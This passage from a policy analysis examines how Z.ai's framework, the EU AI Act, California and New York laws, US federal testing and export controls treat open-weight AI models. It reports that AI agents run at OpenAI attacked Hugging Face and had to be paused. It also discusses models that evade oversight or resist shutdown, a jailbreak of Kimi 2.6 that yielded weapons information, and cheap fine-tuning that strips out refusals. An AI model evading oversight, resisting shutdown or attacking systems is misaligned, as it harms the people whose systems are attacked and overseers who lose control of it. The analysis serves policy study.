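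The framework also doesn't commit Z.ai to repeating the process. Tse and colleagues write almost entirely in recommendations, and Z.ai doesn't promise to retrain its next model for harm, admit outside auditors or withhold a model that crosses a red line. Meta's framework does set out what Meta itself will do, although Meta can rewrite it, as it did in April 2026. The best evidence of Z.ai's intentions is its handling of a single release, GLM-5.3.

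### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Framework 2.0 already covers the risk for AI in general, and a model that tends to evade oversight may do so whether it is open or closed. The most prominent case of 2026 doesn't suggest that open weights were to blame, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran at OpenAI, a closed lab.

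But openness can make the consequences worse even if it doesn't make a loss of control more likely. OpenAI could pause its agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. Z.ai can't pause copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines, and it might never learn that one had misbehaved. Tse and colleagues describe this loss of visibility, but only as a misuse risk. They also explain that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which could affect how an agent responds to oversight as well as whether it refuses requests.

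The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early sign of possible loss of control. Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev, two of the framework's contributors, also worked on that document. The Consensus doesn't compare open and closed models on this point, so it doesn't contradict the framework. But Tse and colleagues accept elsewhere that uncertainty about an irreversible release calls for a wider margin of safety, while for loss of control they wait for evidence, which might arrive only after a developer has released the model.

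A lab could fill this gap without deciding whether openness makes loss of control more likely. Before release, it could test whether its model resists shutdown or hides what it is doing, then repeat the tests after the kind of fine-tuning customers ordinarily do.

### Fixes that nobody has to install

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a fix for a flaw in an open model works only if the people running the model choose to install it. They want companies that adapt or host models to set up their own safety procedures, and hosting sites to check who their customers are. How well this works depends on whom the flaw harms.

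Suppose 1,000 companies run office assistants built on GLM-5.2, and Z.ai discovers that outsiders can take these assistants over. The flaw puts each company at risk, so most have a good reason to update. If 70% do so within a month, 700 are safer and 300 remain exposed. A handful of hosting companies could also protect many customers by updating their copies.

Now suppose the flaw is that GLM-5.2 helps with attacks it should refuse. All 1,000 companies could install the fix without making anyone much safer, because the person who wants that help will keep the old version.

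The licence gives Z.ai little influence over either group. Tse and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee wants providers of open models to specify prohibited uses and inform users of their security responsibilities. The MIT licence does neither. Z.ai could adopt stricter terms for a future model, but Tse and colleagues note that such restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions.

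### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Other Chinese labs release models of similar ability, so an attacker whom Z.ai delays may be able to use one of those instead. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, it acknowledged that the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI but claimed "frontier-level performance" in some categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot also introduced K3 before publishing its weights. In mid-July, it planned to publish them at the end of the month. If the Concordia researcher is right about GLM-5.3, Moonshot didn't publicly give safety as the reason for the wait.

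Moonshot's response to a reported problem is less encouraging. The security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply, and Moonshot didn't answer CBS News either. Moonshot could at least have warned the companies that host Kimi 2.6 and tested K3 for the same weakness.

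In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but did not keep refusing when testers tried again. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro was less capable than GLM-5.2, but an attacker could make about 38 attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

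## European and American rules for open-weight models

Z.ai's framework is not binding, but a law can impose the same duties on every lab that offers models in a market. The European Union regulates the most powerful open models through its AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal law. A few states have rules that apply to open labs, and a voluntary federal testing programme reportedly excludes these labs.

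### What open models escape in Europe

The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A provider must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

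Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The summary could matter because most open releases don't describe their data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences limited to research or to a maximum number of users. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 should qualify. Meta's Llama licence doesn't, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

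A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption, however open its licence. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. Reaching the threshold would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $28 million, if a chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $4 an hour. On the same assumptions, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b come to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, well below the threshold.

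Publishing weights helps outsiders study a model but doesn't stop anyone from misusing it, so openness is a poor reason to excuse a developer from safety tests. Under the EU AI Act, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, this notice is especially valuable for planned open releases because corrections may be harder to make after release.

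### What the Code of Practice asks

A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI signed it and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories test whether their models could help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking. They also test for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, which Z.ai's framework left out. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send the Commission a report on each model.

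Signatories' tests should bring out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Their safeguards should also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that suits their release plans. No open developer can promise much resistance to such attacks, because TAR and similar defences failed quickly in outside tests. A signatory that wants to publish a systemic-risk model may therefore have to show that the model's risks are acceptable with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

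The Code's protections against theft of a model's weights end when the developer publishes the weights. The developer must still report incidents, but may learn of one only from the news.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies an open model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

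By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, equivalent to training the model on another five trillion tokens. At the chip speed and price assumed above, that would cost about $3.3 million.

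Removing the model's refusals with 10 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, about 1/500,000 of the threshold, and costs roughly $7. Deep Ignorance retrained its model on dangerous biology for longer, but still used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the model's original training.

The threshold therefore covers companies that rebuild a model but not people who only strip out its safeguards, which leaves the original developer to guard against such cheap modifications before release. A much lower threshold would have made thousands of harmless fine-tuners regulated providers without making criminals any more likely to register.

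If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the model in the example, the threshold would drop from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², or from $3.3 million of computing to about $93,000. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause its customers to be regulated after much less additional computing. A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, while one that crosses the threshold for a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

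### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

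A recall order can't retrieve published weights, so these powers would protect people most if the Commission used them between the developer's notification and the release. The powers are only a few months old and largely untested on open releases.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that their very large models did not cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable disasters. The duty would have extended to "derivatives", including versions fine-tuned by others, unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Almost every altered copy on a hosting site would have fallen below that threshold, so the original developer's duty would have covered it.

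The bill also required developers to have a way to shut the model down. Open developers objected that they couldn't switch off other people's copies, and the final text limited the requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control. An open lab could therefore have complied while thousands of copies kept running. The duty of care over derivatives was the harder problem, because it might have led a cautious lab to keep its weights private.

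Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He had a point, since the software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules would have been far too small for the bill to cover. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, takes much the same approach.

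| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
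| Main safety duty | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Altered copies | Reasonable care over most of them | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts open weights, but few open models have used enough training compute to be covered. By the rough estimate above, gpt-oss-120b used about 3% of the threshold, and Muse Glimmer is probably below it too. A developer covered by SB 53 must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model and keep its public promises, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer still largely decides what level of risk is acceptable.

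The effect of such a law depends largely on how officials apply it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### A federal test that leaves out open models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and had the National Security Agency's director decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer such a model for government testing up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this programme to create a compulsory licence for publishing models. It doesn't mention open weights, so its definition could cover open-weight models.

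The White House framework that officials presented to companies on 4 August did not cover open-weight models. The White House has kept the document private, so the details come from people it briefed. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be expected to volunteer their models for government review. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models were exempt too. Sources told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. During a review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

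The exemption puts the test in the wrong place, because open labs are the ones that can act on a finding only before publication.

There are practical arguments for the exemption. Leading open models have mostly trailed closed ones by several months, so few would count as state of the art anyway. Chinese labs also have little reason to volunteer. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" and that China doesn't care about that. The burden of including open models would therefore fall mainly on American developers. But if it applied only to the most dangerous models, it would be light for most of those developers, and the case for exempting open models weakens as they catch up with closed ones.

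Officials seem to have had doubts of their own, since they said at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability. The framework was still private in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it remained unclear, among other things, which models it covers. An open lab can't easily plan for a rule it hasn't seen, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

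The public is also learning less from government tests. CAISI, which had published its assessment of GLM-5.2, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Developers of open models often publish no dangerous-capability tests of their own, so the loss of CAISI's reports hurts their users more than it hurts users of well-documented closed models.

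### Autumn 2026

By autumn, federal officials were focused more on where open models came from than on how people might misuse them. A November report from House Republicans examined American companies' reliance on Chinese models. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) writes that in August 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren found the House report vague about security risks but praised its proposal to support American alternatives.

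Three people told Reuters, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the administration was meanwhile discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass a company into switching suppliers, but it wouldn't affect anyone who fine-tunes a Chinese model in secret.

On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, then urged lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

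New federal duties are still possible. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he set up on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, and its head, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory incident reports. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was discussing agents that companies ran themselves, and it is much less clear who would be responsible if a stranger modified GLM-5.3 and used it to attack a hospital.

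### Why export controls fit published weights badly

An export control requires a licence to send something to certain foreigners, so the exporter needs to know who is receiving it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The directive disrupted innocent customers, but it took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models.

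An open lab could comply with such a directive only by checking each applicant's identity before a download, which would replace open release with gated access. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. LLaMA's leak suggests that gated access wouldn't keep the weights from foreign users for long either. American export rules have generally exempted published information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule within months.

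Controls can still restrict what a lab needs to build its next model, including chips, which are harder to copy than a file. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. If enforcement works, the rule might delay a future Kimi or GLM, but it would not affect the versions already in circulation. Any delay would apply to harmless and dangerous models alike.

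Governments can also pressure the companies that run large open models for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. This argument fits the largest models because most users have to rent access to them, though a determined group can rent only the chips and load the weights itself.

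Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions on Chinese labs are "on the table", Lawfare reports. Sanctions would deter law-abiding American businesses from using the labs' models, including businesses that use them for defence, but would do little to stop a criminal who already has the file.

### The argument over restricting open weights

In July 2026, while officials were weighing such measures, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging them not to ban open weights. Others signed later. The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' to detect and simulate new threats, and that openness helps people find and fix flaws, according to CBS News.

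The Hugging Face breach is a real example that supports the letter's argument. But the letter's case against a ban is stronger than any case against testing. A defender who needs a capable model this year can usually wait a few weeks for it to be tested, or use it through a monitored service in the meantime. As a chip-maker, Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote separately that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He worries most about biology, where a capable enough model could turn publicly available material into practical help with spreading disease. He wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models.

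Anthropic earns its money from closed models and could benefit from rules that slow open competitors. Amodei's argument therefore deserves careful examination, though his proposal would also cover Anthropic's own products. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, raised a better objection when he said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Detailed technical rules probably would become outdated that quickly, but a requirement to test a model against current threats before publishing it need not, because testers can update the tests without changing the law.

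Others would restrict only open models above some level of danger and leave the rest alone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse open developers from reducing foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A danger threshold would allow a small hospital model but block one that could guide a novice through a biological attack. It could also keep risk from slowly building up as each lab compares its model only with the last one.

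The threshold for such rules is hard to set. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, while tests for dangerous abilities measure it more directly but give uncertain results. A country that acts alone may also lose influence without gaining much safety. According to a second article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight work would send the governments, universities and start-ups that depend on open models to Chinese models.

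This is a strong objection to a general shutdown but a weaker one to a high threshold, which would rarely apply to the models those users need. Whatever American law requires of American labs, someone in Ohio can still download a dangerous model from Beijing. Even so, pre-release testing above a high threshold looks like the best of these options. It would take an open lab a few weeks, and no one can change the outcome after the model is released.

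### Do the rules reach research?

Almost all of these rules apply only when a lab releases a model or does a very large training run. The AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its systemic-risk duties start earlier, since the Code of Practice calls for evaluations during development. A lab that planned to train a huge model for a harmful purpose would at least have to tell the Commission about it, but might not have to if the model were small.

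SB 53 goes further in covering how large developers use their frontier models internally. They must assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades human control, and regularly send summaries to California's emergency services office. These summaries could have given officials some warning of the kind of behaviour that led to OpenAI's pauses, but the law lets the company decide whether to pause.

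Two proposals would add more disclosure. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that companies report how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the bill's chances, but Trump could veto it.

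Both proposals concern one line of research at the largest companies. Neither would have required Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to tell anyone before it reversed its toxicity model overnight. The American policy on dangerous biology does cover research directly, but it is enforced through federal funding, which companies like Meta and Z.ai can do without.
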